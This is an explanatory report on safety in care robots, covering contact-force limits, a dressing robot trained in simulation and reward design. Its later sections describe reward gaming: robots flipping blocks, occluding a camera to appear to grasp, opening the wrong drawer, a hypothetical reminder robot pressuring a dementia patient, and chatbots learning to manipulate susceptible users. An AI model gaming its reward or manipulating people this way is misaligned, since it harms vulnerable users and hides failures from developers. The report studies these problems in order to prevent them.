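A large contact area does not guarantee comfort, however. Lucas and colleagues pressed square aluminium blocks of three sizes against volunteers' arms. Just above the elbow, pain began at an average of 20 N with the 7 mm block, 64 N with the 14 mm block and only 32 N with the 24 mm block. They could not explain why the largest block hurt at a lower force than the middle one. Behrens and Pliske found that people tolerated more force from a 30 mm foam block than from a 14 mm metal one, so soft padding may matter as much as size. A lifting robot therefore needs to sense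 where the pressure peaks, for example under the edge of its forearm or over a bony hip, as well as the total load.

The direction of the force also matters. The plungers pressed straight into the skin, but a person being moved also slides. If a robot holds a 50 kg person on a surface tilted by 20 degrees, about 168 N of their weight acts along the surface. Friction has to carry that load unless something else stops the slide, and this friction drags the skin sideways over the tissue underneath. This shear is one of the main causes of skin tears. *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database* (2026) now includes thresholds for shearing contact, but they come from pig tissue and cover only the hand and fingers, not the back or thighs of an older person.

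How much pressure is safe depends on how long it lasts. The Mainz machine increased the force by 2 to 5 N per second and took between 12 and 29 seconds to reach the median pain threshold at the fingertip. But pressure ulcers develop over hours, at pressures far below any in the table, when a person's weight cuts off the blood supply to the skin. A robot could stay well within every force limit while setting someone down and still injure them by leaving a strap under their thigh all afternoon.

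The strain a force puts on the joints depends partly on posture. If a robot pulls sideways on an outstretched hand with 140 N, the clamping limit for the hand, and the hand is 55 cm from the shoulder, the turning force at the shoulder is 77 newton-metres, about the same as holding a 14 kg weight at arm's length. This may badly injure a stiff shoulder without harming the hand. Lifting a person under the arms also strains the shoulders. Each side carries about 245 N, which exceeds the 210 N clamping limit for the shoulders and pushes the joints upwards. Carers learn to avoid this hold, although it needs no more total force than a safe one.

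A single force limit is useful mainly for stopping the robot during unintended contact, when a blunt part of it bumps into or briefly presses on a known part of the body. For deliberate contact such as lifting or dressing, a robot also needs limits on peak pressure, sliding, duration and the position of the joints. With these limits, the permitted total force can be higher for a well-supported lift than for a pull on one hand.

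## A dressing robot trained in simulation and adjusted with trials on people

Pulling a sleeve onto someone's arm takes much less force than lifting them, but the sleeve hides the arm, and the arm may move. To address both problems, Hao and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University trained a robot by reinforcement learning in simulation, adjusted it using recordings of people moving their arms, and then tested it on 12 people. Few other robots trained this way have touched people while doing a care task. The oldest volunteer was 39, so the study did not involve older people.

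### What the robot could learn in simulation

*One Policy to Dress Them All* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method used in the first stage. Its simulator represents a garment as small particles connected by springs. Simulated people of varied builds, between 1.5 and 1.9 m tall, hold out an arm while a gripper pulls a hospital gown or one of four cardigans onto it. A single policy struggled to learn every arm pose at once, so the researchers divided the poses into 27 groups and trained a policy on each. They then trained one "student" policy to imitate all 27 while continuing its own reinforcement learning. In simulation, the student covered 68% of the upper arm, compared with 34% for a policy trained directly on all the poses.

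The 2023 robot scanned the whole arm before dressing began and kept using that scan after the sleeve covered the arm. This works only if the arm stays in place. In a small trial, the robot still worked when one volunteer bent an elbow inwards by 5 degrees but failed at 10. Hao and colleagues instead gave their policy data only on the part of the arm that the camera could see at each moment.

The researchers then ran the new policy through more than 8,000 simulated attempts and kept the best 2,514, in which the sleeve covered at least 70% of the upper arm and the gripper did not turn inwards too early at the elbow. The version used on the real robot learned by imitating these attempts, which came from reinforcement learning rather than from a human carer.

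The simulated arms stayed still because the cloth was too unstable around moving arms. This kind of simulator advances in small time steps, and a moving arm can overlap the cloth at the end of a step. The program then has to push the cloth's particles back out of the arm, which can make the cloth jump. Otherwise, the cloth passes through the arm.

Force is also difficult to simulate, because it depends on how the cloth stretches, catches and rubs against skin. Wang and colleagues warn that the force units in their simulator do not correspond to newtons. When the simulated force gets too high, the cloth passes through the arm, so the simulator is least realistic at the forces that would most endanger a real person. The simulated garments also stretch more and have less friction than real ones, so the robot can succeed in simulation with movements that would snag a real sleeve.

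In *Haptic Data Simulation for Robot-Assisted Dressing*, Yu, Kapusta and colleagues (2017) had some success tuning a simulator to match real force measurements. A program trained on their simulated forces classified the outcome of real dressing attempts with 93% accuracy. But Sun, Wang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Force-Constrained Visual Policy* that such tuning works for a known garment and a fixed pose, and that large errors remain when the garment deforms in new ways.

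The 2023 policy succeeded in all 50 attempts on a rigid mannequin but in only 57% of 425 attempts on people aged 19 to 29. The people held a wider range of poses, but the policy succeeded less often even in the pose closest to the mannequin's. Wang and colleagues suggest this was because some people's arms differed from those in training and because people moved slightly without noticing.

### Adjusting the policy with 192 recorded attempts

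For the second stage, eight volunteers each took part in 24 dressing attempts, one for every combination of three garments and eight arm movements. The researchers asked them to move more slowly than usual. The robot used its simulation-trained policy while the team recorded the points captured by the camera and the force at the gripper. 95% of the force readings were below 8 newtons, about the weight of 800 grams.

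In the third stage, the policy learned from these recordings by offline reinforcement learning. A learned reward model, described in the next section, first scored how well the dressing was going at each moment. An algorithm, implicit Q-learning, then estimated how well each recorded action had turned out compared with others in similar situations, and shifted the policy towards the better ones. The algorithm did not need to estimate the value of unrecorded movements. But the policy is unlikely to learn a useful movement, such as backing out of a snag, if the recordings contain no good example of it.

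The researchers also added force sensing at this stage. The policy's network processes the camera's points in a series of layers, each of which produces a set of numbers called features. A small additional network takes in the measured force and adjusts these features:

$$F_i' = \Gamma_i \odot F_i + B_i$$

Here *Fᵢ* stands for the visual features at layer *i*, and ⊙ means multiplying element by element. The small network calculates the scaling factors Γᵢ and the shifts *Bᵢ* from the force. The robot can therefore move differently in response to the same view of a sleeve, depending on whether the cloth is sliding freely or pulling tight.

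To find out which parts of the method mattered, Hao and colleagues used a second simulator, in which simplified arms made of cylinders could move. They adjusted the policy with 204 attempts recorded there and ran 1,680 test attempts for each version. The unadjusted policy covered 36% of the upper arm on average. Adjusting it without force sensing raised this to 44%, and adding force sensing raised it to 64%. A policy of the same design that learned only from the 204 attempts reached 49%, so the earlier training with motionless arms also helped.

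### The earlier approach: predicting force before each movement

Earlier dressing robots used force sensing in a different way. At the Georgia Institute of Technology, Erickson, Clever and Kemp (2017) had a robot pull a hospital gown onto a person's arm by choosing the movements with the lowest predicted force on the body. At Carnegie Mellon, Sun and colleagues later combined this idea with the policy from *One Policy to Dress Them All*. At each step, their system generates a set of possible movements, and a separate network predicts the force that each would cause. The system discards those above a threshold and carries out the one that the policy rates most highly among the rest:

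$$a^{*}=\arg\max_{a}\ \pi(a\mid o)\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(o,F,a)\le\tau$$

In this formula, π(*a* | *o*) is the probability that the policy gives to action *a* after observation *o*. The predicted force *d* depends on the observation, the last five force measurements *F* and the action. The threshold τ was 5.4 newtons, which the researchers thought would be comfortable.

The researchers trained the prediction network on 264 real dressing attempts with 11 people, then tested the system on 10 others, aged 19 to 36, who kept their arms still. On average, the sleeve covered 81% of the arm with the filter and 71% without it. The force exceeded the threshold by an average of 0.09 newtons with the filter, compared with at least 0.34 newtons for the two versions without the filter. The filter improved both safety and performance because a high predicted force often meant that the sleeve was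 about to catch.

The filter could not guarantee a low force, partly because its predictions could be wrong. Also, in about 4% of steps, every candidate movement had a predicted force above the threshold, and the robot carried out the movement with the lowest predicted force instead of stopping. That would happen about twice in a 50-step attempt.

Arm movement makes the predictions much less reliable because the network has no information about where the arm will go next. Suppose it predicts 4 newtons for a short pull towards the shoulder. If the person drops their arm by 10 cm during that pull, the sleeve tightens and the force may be far higher. In the simulator with moving arms, adding the filter raised the average coverage of the upper arm only from 36% to 37%. Hao and colleagues also object that the movement with the least force does not always help to dress the person.

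Their own policy responds to force after the robot senses it and learns which responses help. This improved dressing but removed a safeguard that checked proposed movements for excessive force before the robot carried them out. A developer could still add such a check, but it would need to predict the person's movements.

### The test with twelve people

Each of the 12 volunteers took part in 22 attempts with two garments, a jacket and a plaid shirt. The garments were new to the robot and had long, narrow sleeves that did not stretch, which made them harder to put on than those in the recordings. Of the 264 attempts, 168 used the new policy, 48 used the simulation-trained policy without adjustment, and 48 used the version with the force filter.

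The volunteers copied six movements from videos and improvised a seventh. The table gives the average share of the arm that the sleeve covered when the robot used the new policy.

| Arm movement | Upper arm covered | Whole arm covered |
|---|---|---|
| Waving | 87% | 93% |
| Using a phone | 86% | 92% |
| Receiving a bottle | 84% | 92% |
| Rubbing the nose | 74% | 84% |
| Improvised | 74% | 86% |
| Scratching the head | 73% | 86% |
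| Lowering the arm | 40% | 60% |
| All movements | 74% | 85% |

The upper-arm figure is the more useful of the two, because a sleeve that only reaches the elbow already covers about half of the arm. If the upper arm is 30 cm long, covering 74% of it leaves the sleeve about 8 cm short of the shoulder. Complete failures can also go unnoticed in an average. In the 2023 study, the sleeve covered 71% of the upper arm on average, but only 57% of attempts reached a marker four-fifths of the way up.

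The new policy covered more of the arm than either alternative in the 48 attempts where all three faced the same movements and garments. Hao and colleagues say on their project page that the other two often failed to get past the upper arm. Their videos also show the new policy adapting to the person's posture. The robot made a wide turn around the elbow when one volunteer kept a forearm sharply bent to scroll on a phone, and pulled directly towards the shoulder when another left the arm almost straight.

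The volunteers typically agreed that the new policy had dressed them successfully, used appropriate force, felt comfortable and coped with their movements. The median ratings for the other two versions were neutral or "somewhat agree". The differences between the new policy and the other two were statistically significant, except when it was compared with the unadjusted one on coping with movement. The study set out to improve this ability, and the evidence for it comes mainly from how far the sleeve went.

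These results show that a modest number of recordings can make a policy trained in simulation much more useful on real people. However, 168 attempts are far too few to rule out rare injuries, as a later section explains.

### Safeguards outside the policy

The robot had three main safeguards that did not depend on what the policy had learned. One was impedance control, which makes a robot arm behave as if a spring connected the gripper to its target position. If something holds the gripper back, it gives way instead of forcing its way to the target. The pull grows with the distance to the target:

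$$F = K\,(x_{\text{target}}-x)$$

If the stiffness *K* were 200 newtons per metre, for example, a gripper held 5 cm short of its target would pull with 10 newtons. A lower stiffness would make the pull gentler but might not get a tight sleeve over the elbow. Impedance control also works between the policy's decisions, which matters because the policy chose a new movement only about once a second. Most of this delay came from the program that finds the garment in the camera image, but faster programs missed parts of the cloth.

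The second safeguard ended the attempt if the force exceeded 18 newtons. Sun and colleagues had set their limit at 15 newtons. Such a stop acts only after the force is present, so it limits how long a hard pull lasts but does not prevent one. The measurement is also imprecise, because the robot estimates the force at its gripper from the torques in its joints. The estimate does not show where the force acts on the body or how widely it is spread.

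The volunteers could also stop the robot by asking. The other stopping rules, which mainly prevented wasted time, ended an attempt after 80 steps or after more than 10 steps in a row without progress. The robot could therefore pull on a caught sleeve for about 10 seconds if the force stayed below 18 newtons and the person did not object.

### Why lowering the arm and turning early caused failures

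The robot had by far the most difficulty when volunteers lowered an arm. In one failure, the sleeve caught beneath the volunteer's elbow. Hao and colleagues suggest two causes. The garment almost completely hid the lowered arm, so the policy had little visual information. Some volunteers also found it hard to lower an arm in a long sleeve that the robot was holding, and they pulled hard enough to drag the garment and the gripper down. The recordings probably contained few such struggles, because the garments used in them had wide sleeves or elastic fabric.

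Testing in simulation had not revealed this weakness. In the second simulator, the sleeve covered 70% of the upper arm when the simulated person lowered the arm, but only 35% when they scratched their head. In the trials with people, it covered 40% when they lowered the arm and 73% when they scratched their head. The two tests used different garments and separately adjusted policies, so the figures are not directly comparable, but a developer who relied on the simulator would have expected head-scratching to be the harder movement.

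The other failure occurred as a volunteer scratched their head. The robot has to pull the sleeve along the forearm, turn at the elbow and then pull towards the shoulder. This time, it turned while the sleeve was still on the forearm, moved sideways in front of the volunteer and stopped making progress. The volunteer's raised arm had stretched the garment and hidden the elbow from the camera. By the time the volunteer's arm returned to its starting position, the gripper was too far away to recover easily.

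Wang and colleagues had already listed this fault, the early turn, among the causes of failure in 2023, and Hao and colleagues had removed every simulated attempt that contained one. They defined an early turn as any step in which the gripper moved to the inner side of the arm while near the elbow, meaning alongside the last quarter of the forearm or the first quarter of the upper arm.

The fault may have come back for several reasons. The filtered examples could teach the policy to turn at the elbow, but not to find an elbow it couldn't see. Removing the bad attempts may also have removed examples of recovering from a mistake. The 192 recordings of real people did not go through the same filter, so they may have contained early turns, although the reward should have discouraged the policy from copying them.

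The fault would also be hard to detect while the robot is working, because the test for early turns needs the exact positions of the hand, elbow and shoulder. A simulator can supply these, but a real robot has to estimate them from a camera image, and the estimate is likely to be worst when the sleeve hides the elbow. A monitor that relied on the same camera could therefore fail at the same moment as the policy.

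### What would change with a frail person

Healthy volunteers can only roughly imitate tremor and spasticity. A tremor from Parkinson's disease typically repeats four to six times a second, so a policy that acts once a second can at best respond to the arm's average position. That may be enough for a small tremor in a loose sleeve. A sudden spasm is more dangerous because the person's arm could jerk against the sleeve before the policy chooses its next movement. Until then, only the robot's compliant arm and force stop could protect the person.

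The safety margin for pain may be smaller. If the robot pulled sideways with 18 newtons on a hand 55 cm from the shoulder, the turning force at the shoulder would be about 10 newton-metres, the same as holding a 1.8 kg weight at arm's length. Most young adults would find this easy, but it could hurt someone with a frozen shoulder. A lower force limit would be gentler, but the robot would stop more often with the sleeve half on.

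Asking the robot to stop does not work for people who cannot feel or report pain. *Hybrid Control Strategies for Safe and Adaptive Robot-Assisted Dressing* (2025) describes a robot that slows down when the user signals discomfort and abandons the task if necessary. When it detects a snag, it either asks the user for help through a chatbot or changes its path. Of these measures, only changing the path works without a response from the user.

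A person with dementia may also pull their arm down and away because they do not understand why a machine is pulling at their sleeve. This is much like the movement that the robot handled worst. Hao and colleagues trained their policy to keep dressing a person despite uncooperative movements, such as scratching an itch. The policy has no separate signal for refusal, so it may keep dressing someone who is trying to get away. A human carer would be expected to notice the distress and stop.

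Stopping halfway can also leave the person in difficulty, with one arm in a sleeve that the gripper is still holding. The researchers were there to free the volunteers, but a frail person alone at home might be stuck or pull hard enough to lose their balance. A home version would need a way to release the garment safely and call for help.

Sun and colleagues believe that their force predictions would work for older people if the network learned from older people's data, but they have not tested this. Collecting that data would be difficult. Sessions in Hao and colleagues' study lasted 1 to 1.5 hours, and the arm had to start within the robot's reach. Each attempt took one to two minutes, and some of the people who most need help with dressing could not hold an arm out for that long. A robot for them might have to support the arm as well as dress it.

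### Newer robots for moving people and tight openings

More recent dressing robots have reduced some of these problems. The imitation-trained robot in *Dressing in Motion* plans its movements 15 times a second and corrects them more than 50 times a second as the person's arm moves. The person keeps their arm still until the hand is in the sleeve. After that, the robot covered the whole arm on average during four repetitive movements, including waving, but only 77% of it while the person used a phone and 50% while they took an object. Its performance declined when people swung their arms by 80 to 100 cm about once a second. The robot is better at following an arm but not necessarily gentler, because its policy does not use force sensing and its force limit was 120 newtons, more than six times the limit Hao and colleagues used.

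*Wearing A Coat* (2026) uses two robot arms to put both sleeves of a coat on a person. Its simulator is differentiable, so an algorithm can calculate how a small change in an input would alter the result. In one trial, the person helped by adjusting their stance and reaching towards the garment, and the robot followed these movements. This suits someone who is stiff or weak but can cooperate. The trial provides little evidence about dressing someone who resists or cannot follow what is happening.

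Simulating people who move remains a weak point. In *GenPHRI*, by a different group of Wang and colleagues, the robot reached 92% of its scratching targets in simulation when the person's arm moved, but only 63% with real people. The training data contained no moving people, and the policy did not use force measurements. The researchers also did not simulate soft bodies because it required too much computing power.

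Tight openings are a separate difficulty. *Geometry-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Close-Fitting Wearable Insertion* (Tsukakoshi, Miller and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-armed robot that pulls a flexible bracelet over a hand. A jacket sleeve has slack, so the gripper can be a few centimetres off without much harm. But the bracelet's opening measures about 10 by 6 cm, and a small error can trap a finger or make the opening collapse. Gloves and compression stockings could pose similar problems.

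The bracelet policy receives the robot's own position and the locations of a few points on the hand and the bracelet's opening, rather than the bracelet's full shape. Cameras can measure these points on the real robot, so the policy depends less on the simulator's model of how the bracelet deforms. Tsukakoshi and colleagues trained the policy by reinforcement learning in simulation, using physics steps of two milliseconds to reduce objects passing through each other. They then ran it on the real robot without further training.

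The robot succeeded in 84.7% of simulated attempts, with success falling from 94% to 52% as the hand's position and angle varied more widely. The real robot succeeded in 15 of 20 attempts on the hand of a motionless mannequin. Its most common failure was moving too far, and others included snagging and twisting the opening.

The sleeve robot provides stronger evidence for care than the bracelet robot because it dressed people who moved and it measured force. The bracelet robot had no force sensing and was not tested on people, and its developers slowed it to about half speed to protect the equipment. If a bracelet catches on a mannequin's thumb, the attempt simply fails, but if it catches on a hand with arthritis, it could bend a painful joint. Tsukakoshi and colleagues plan to add force sensing and test the robot with real users.

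## What the dressing robot is rewarded for, and how rewards are gamed

To learn from the 192 recorded dressing attempts, the training algorithm needed a reward for every moment in them. Hao and colleagues calculated each reward from how far the dressing seemed to have progressed and how hard the robot was pulling. The formula is short enough to work out how much a hard pull lowers the reward.

### A force penalty that stops growing at 8 newtons

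The reward at each step is

$$r=\text{clamp}\left(r_{\text{progress}}-0.1\,\min\left(1,\frac{\lVert f\rVert}{8\ \text{N}}\right)^{2}\right)$$

Here *r*progress is a learned score for how well the dressing is going, and ‖*f*‖ is the measured force. Clamping means a total above 1 counts as 1 and a total below −1 counts as −1. The table shows only the force part.

| Force | Effect on the reward | Cost of one more newton |
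|---|---|---|
| 2 N | −0.006 | 0.008 |
| 4 N | −0.025 | 0.014 |
| 7 N | −0.077 | 0.023 |
| 8 N | −0.1 | 0 |
| 18 N | −0.1 | 0 |

The penalty rises smoothly with force up to 8 newtons and stays constant above that. A pull of 18 newtons, the limit for the robot's separate safety stop, therefore reduces the reward by the same amount as a pull of 8. Hao and colleagues describe the penalty as a smooth, increasing cost, which is true only up to 8 newtons.

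This follows from the formula, but the researchers do not report that the robot learned to pull hard, and the volunteers generally found its force appropriate.

The 8-newton figure comes from the recordings, where few readings were higher. It describes how hard the unadjusted robot pulled on healthy people in their twenties, not how much force a body can take. The cap may exist because the force readings are noisy. Without it, a single false reading of 40 newtons would subtract 2.5 from the reward, which is more than the reward's whole range.

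An example with invented progress scores shows how the cap could matter. Suppose that a sleeve has caught at the elbow, and that the progress score is 0.4 while it is stuck and 0.6 once it is free. The robot can work the sleeve loose in five steps at 4 newtons, or free it in one step at 16 newtons and then continue at 4. Over six steps, without discounting, the rewards are

$$\text{gentle: }5(0.4-0.025)+(0.6-0.025)=2.45$$

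$$\text{hard: }(0.4-0.1)+5(0.6-0.025)=3.175$$

Training would favour the hard pull. For the gentle method to earn more reward, a designer would have to raise the weight on force from 0.1 to about 1.07. If the penalty kept growing above 8 newtons, a weight of about 0.21 would be enough.

The study's design made this outcome less likely. The recordings contained few hard pulls to learn from, and the compliant arm and the force stop worked regardless of the reward. A robot that used the same reward but learned from new attempts would have more chances to find that hard pulls reduce its reward only slightly.

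The reward also leaves out much of what matters in dressing someone. It has no term for a twisted shoulder, a cry of pain or an attempt to pull away. The simulation reward includes a penalty for coming too close to the person, but the real-world reward does not. It also does not use the volunteers' answers to the questionnaire they filled in after each recorded attempt.

### Where the progress score comes from

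A simulator can calculate exactly how far the sleeve has moved up the arm, but a real robot has only a camera image. Hao and colleagues therefore trained a reward model to estimate progress from the camera's points and the robot's action.

They trained it on comparisons between pairs of images. For 4,000 pairs, they asked a vision-language model, a network that takes in both images and text, which image came closer to "successfully dressing the jacket onto the arm". For another 4,000 pairs, they used the clock and labelled the later image in an attempt as the better one. The reward model then learned scores that reproduce these choices. If it gives scores *r*A and *r*B to moments A and B, the probability that A is the better one is

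$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}$$

A lead of 1 point corresponds to a probability of 73%, and a lead of 2 points to 88%. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same amount to every score does not change them. The comparisons therefore do not determine where the scale starts, but the clamp caps the total reward at 1. If an almost fully dressed arm scored 1.2 and a hard pull lowered the total to 1.1, the clamp would turn both values into 1, and the robot would lose no reward for pulling hard.

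Ranking later images above earlier ones works well when an attempt succeeds, because each image shows the sleeve a little higher, but it produces wrong labels when an attempt fails. If the sleeve reaches the elbow at step 20, catches, and slips back towards the wrist by step 40, this method still ranks step 40 above step 20, although the person is less dressed than before. A reward model trained on such labels may reward the robot for tugging at a caught sleeve.

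Many other robot reward models rely on the same assumption. In their survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) object that real progress is uneven. A robot may spend a long time on careful alignment and then complete much of the task at once, so a reward model has to distinguish slow but useful work from a lack of progress. They also recommend combining images with force or touch sensing, because images can miss small changes such as an unstable grip. The dressing robot's progress model did not use force data.

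Labels based on time can still be useful. In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model on the order of video frames and used its scores to decide which demonstrated movements a robot should imitate most closely. This improved performance on all four real-world tasks they tested. On a scale from 0 to 1, however, the model's estimates were within 0.2 of the time-based label in only 50.6% of cases. The label measures only elapsed time, so even perfect agreement would not show that the model could detect a stuck robot.

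Vision-language models make different mistakes. Hao and colleagues found that the models' labels were noisy and inconsistent when the images were ambiguous. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) tested the same labelling method on videos of other robot tasks, using GPT-5 mini. When two attempts at a task differed in quality, the method chose the better one 55.5% of the time, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. The paper's own reward model, also called Robometer, was right 82.5% of the time. It compares whole videos, while the labelling method compared only the final images.

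To find out which labels worked best for dressing, Hao and colleagues trained three versions of the policy and tested them on people.

| Labels used to train the reward model | Upper arm covered | Whole arm covered |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 from the vision-language model and 4,000 from time | 73% | 87% |
| 8,000 from the vision-language model | 66% | 84% |
| 8,000 from time | 61% | 77% |

The mixture did best, which makes sense if the two sources make different errors. But only three people took part, with three arm movements each, so every percentage is an average of nine attempts. On a 30 cm upper arm, the mixture's lead over the vision-language model alone is about 2 cm. The comparison measured only how far the sleeve went, not how gentle the dressing was.

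### Older cases of reward gaming

Robots were gaming their rewards long before researchers used vision-language models to score them. In 2017, Popov and colleagues at DeepMind trained a simulated arm to stack a red block on a blue one. One version of the reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm raised that face by flipping the block over instead of lifting it.

In the same year, Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots using human judgements. People watched pairs of short video clips and chose the better one, and a reward model learned from their choices. One robot hand was supposed to grasp an object, but instead it moved between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to grasp the object. The researchers fixed this by adding lines to the scene that made depth easier to see.

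The simulated hand is the closer parallel to dressing because the fault came from the camera's limited view. A dressing robot with a single camera could in principle earn a high progress score by stretching the cloth across the side of the arm facing the camera while the sleeve was caught on the far side.

### How accurate learned reward models are now

Developers want reward models that work for many tasks, so that they do not have to design a new reward for each one. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 vision-language models on 2,831 videos of real robots. Each model scored the result from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion), and its scores were compared with correct scores that people had checked. The researchers' own model, RoboReward 8B, did best, with an average error of 0.665 points. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google DeepMind had trained specifically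 on robot data, came eleventh.

Newer models have reduced the error. *FLORA* (Leng, Man and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.400 for its NVIDIA reward model and 0.554 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *D&A* (2026) reports 0.63 for GPT-6 Astra with different prompting, so the result depends on the prompting as well as the model.

| Reward model | Average error on the 1–5 scale | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | Lee and colleagues |
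| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | Lee and colleagues |
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | Lee and colleagues |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.63 | *D&A* |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.554 | Leng and colleagues |
| Flora | 0.400 | Leng and colleagues |

The same average error can come from very different mistakes. A model would have an average error of 0.4 if it were one point off in 40% of attempts, or if it gave 5 points to a complete failure in 10% of attempts and scored the rest correctly. The second pattern is much worse for training, because the robot can learn to repeat the failures that earn full marks.

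Such mistakes do occur. When scoring attempts to pull out a drawer, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave 5 out of 5 to one that left the drawer closed and 2 out of 5 to one that opened it. *TrustRoboReward* (2026) describes a robot that was told to put an onion into a pot but left it on the table and moved an egg instead. Four earlier models gave this attempt 4 or 5 out of 5.

Lee and colleagues also used the scores to train a real robot arm on two tasks. The table shows how often the arm succeeded in 20 trials.

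| Source of the reward | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

The learned reward taught the robot a great deal, but a person's judgement was still better. In a separate real-robot experiment, Liang and colleagues found that a smaller version of RoboReward correctly identified 6 successes during training but counted 45 failures as successes. It often gave the top score when the robot handled the wrong object. On the same task, Robometer correctly identified 18 successes and counted no failures as successes. In another task, the robot had to put corn into a pot standing in a dish rack. RoboReward often counted corn dropped near the pot as a success, and the trained robot kept dropping it into various parts of the rack.

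For a care robot, recognising when something goes wrong may matter more than scoring the final result. Leng and colleagues tested this ability on 40 recordings of two-armed robots, which people had labelled in half-second steps. A step counted as a failure if it ruined the task, made it impossible to complete, or was unsafe or destructive. Flora found 53.3% of the failed steps and GPT-6 Astra found none. Flora also flagged about 11% of normal steps as failures. If one step in 100 were a failure, only about one in 21 of Flora's alarms would be correct.

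*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared 27 reward models and similar evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots. The step-by-step scores tracked the time elapsed in an attempt more closely than the actual state of the task, which is the weakness of labels based on time. None of the evaluators signalled when a video did not show what they needed to judge the task. With a dressing robot, the view would often be blocked because the sleeve hides the elbow. The survey also cites a real-robot experiment by Tian and colleagues in which learned reward models overrated unsafe behaviour that human evaluators rejected.

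These benchmarks and experiments concern general object handling, not care for older people, so they provide little evidence about whether a reward model can recognise that a person is uncomfortable.

### A robot that learned to open the wrong drawer

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a robot can learn to make a particular mistake more often even when the reward model gives successes higher scores than failures and the robot succeeds more often after training. A developer might trust the reward model because of those two results.

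Researchers trained a robot policy in simulation to open the middle drawer out of several, using Robometer as the reward. The success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%, but the robot also opened the upper drawer instead more often, an increase of 10.9 points from 14.1%. When the reward came from the simulator's own record of the correct drawer, the success rate rose by 13.9 points and the wrong-drawer rate by only 1.6, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

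The researchers then ran the trained policies on a real robot arm, with 120 trials for each kind of reward.

| Policy | Correct drawer opened | Wrong drawer opened |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained with Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained with the simulator's record | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Robometer did not prefer the wrong drawer. On average it gave successes 0.64, wrong-drawer attempts 0.61 and all attempts together 0.32. Most failed attempts achieved very little and scored low, so opening any drawer looked like an improvement. Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for training that rewards the policy but also penalises it for moving too far from its original behaviour. The ideal result of such training is

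$$p_{\text{new}}(\tau)\propto p_{\text{old}}(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

where τ is an attempt, *r* its reward, and β sets how strongly training holds the policy to its old behaviour. Suppose for simplicity that every attempt scores exactly the average for its type and that β is 1. Successes would then rise from 17% to 23% of attempts and wrong drawers from 14% to 18%, while the other failures would fall from 69% to 58%.

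With light training, a type of attempt therefore becomes more common if it scores above the average of the attempts it can replace, even if it scores below a success. This is why the usual accuracy test, which measures how often a success scores above a failure, missed the problem. Robometer ranked a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but only 54% of the time when the failure involved the wrong drawer.

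Opening the wrong drawer in a laboratory is harmless, but bringing someone the wrong box of tablets can harm them. A developer who counted only correct deliveries would see the robot improving but would not see how often it brought the wrong tablets.

### A reminder robot that wants to hear "yes"

A hypothetical robot reminds a person with dementia to take their medicine. It asks, "Will you take your tablet now?" and receives 1 point whenever the person says yes. This reward seems reasonable because the reply is easy to record and agreement is usually a good sign.

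If the person says yes 30% of the time, asking once earns an average of 0.3 points and asking ten times earns 3. The robot would learn to keep asking, even after the person had taken the tablet. Subtracting 0.1 points per question would not help, because each question would still earn 0.2 points on average. Limiting the reward to one yes per dose would not solve the problem either, because ten questions would produce at least one yes 97% of the time, if the answers were independent, compared with 30% for one question.

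The designer could instead reward the robot for the share of its questions that receive a yes. Suppose the person agrees 90% of the time after breakfast but only 40% of the time in the evening, when they are tired and confused. Asking at both times gives an average of 65%, while asking only after breakfast gives 90%. The robot would learn to skip the evening reminder, which the person needs most.

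A person can also say yes without swallowing anything. People with dementia may agree out of politeness or habit, or forget a minute later what they agreed to. Because the person's answers determine the reward, a robot that can choose its words will learn to influence the person with whichever wording gets the most agreement, such as "Your daughter will be upset if you don't."

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained chatbots on ratings from simulated users. Some chatbots learned to manipulate users into giving good ratings. When only 2% of the users were susceptible, the chatbots learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well towards everyone else. The study did not test robots or real users, but the result is worrying for dementia care because the people who are easiest to influence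 may be a small part of a trial, and good average ratings could hide what happens to them.

A milder form of reward gaming is sycophancy, in which a language model tells people what they want to hear. Luo and colleagues, citing Shapira and colleagues (2026), note that sycophancy grows under the same condition as the wrong-drawer mistakes, when agreeable answers earn more reward than the average answer.

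A better reward would depend on whether the person took the right dose at the right time. A dispenser could record when someone removes a tablet, and the robot could earn at most one point per scheduled dose. The robot would then gain nothing from repeated agreement, but it could still earn the point if the person dropped the tablet or hid it in a pocket. The New Hampshire robot avoids these incentives because its reminders follow a written protocol, but it cannot discover a better time to ask by itself.

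### More accurate reward models and human checks

Luo and colleagues propose a check that developers can run before training. The existing policy makes a few hundred attempts, and a person or simulator labels each one as a success, a particular kind of mistake or another failure. If the mistake scores higher on average than the attempts it can replace, training will probably make it more common. The check correctly predicted the result in all nine of their studies, and they made seven of those predictions before training. It took between 120 and 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for a single training run.

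The 192 dressing recordings would be enough for a similar check. Someone could mark the attempts in which the robot pulled hard or the volunteer looked uncomfortable, then compare the average reward for those attempts with the average for all attempts. If the marked attempts scored higher, the reward would need to change before any training.

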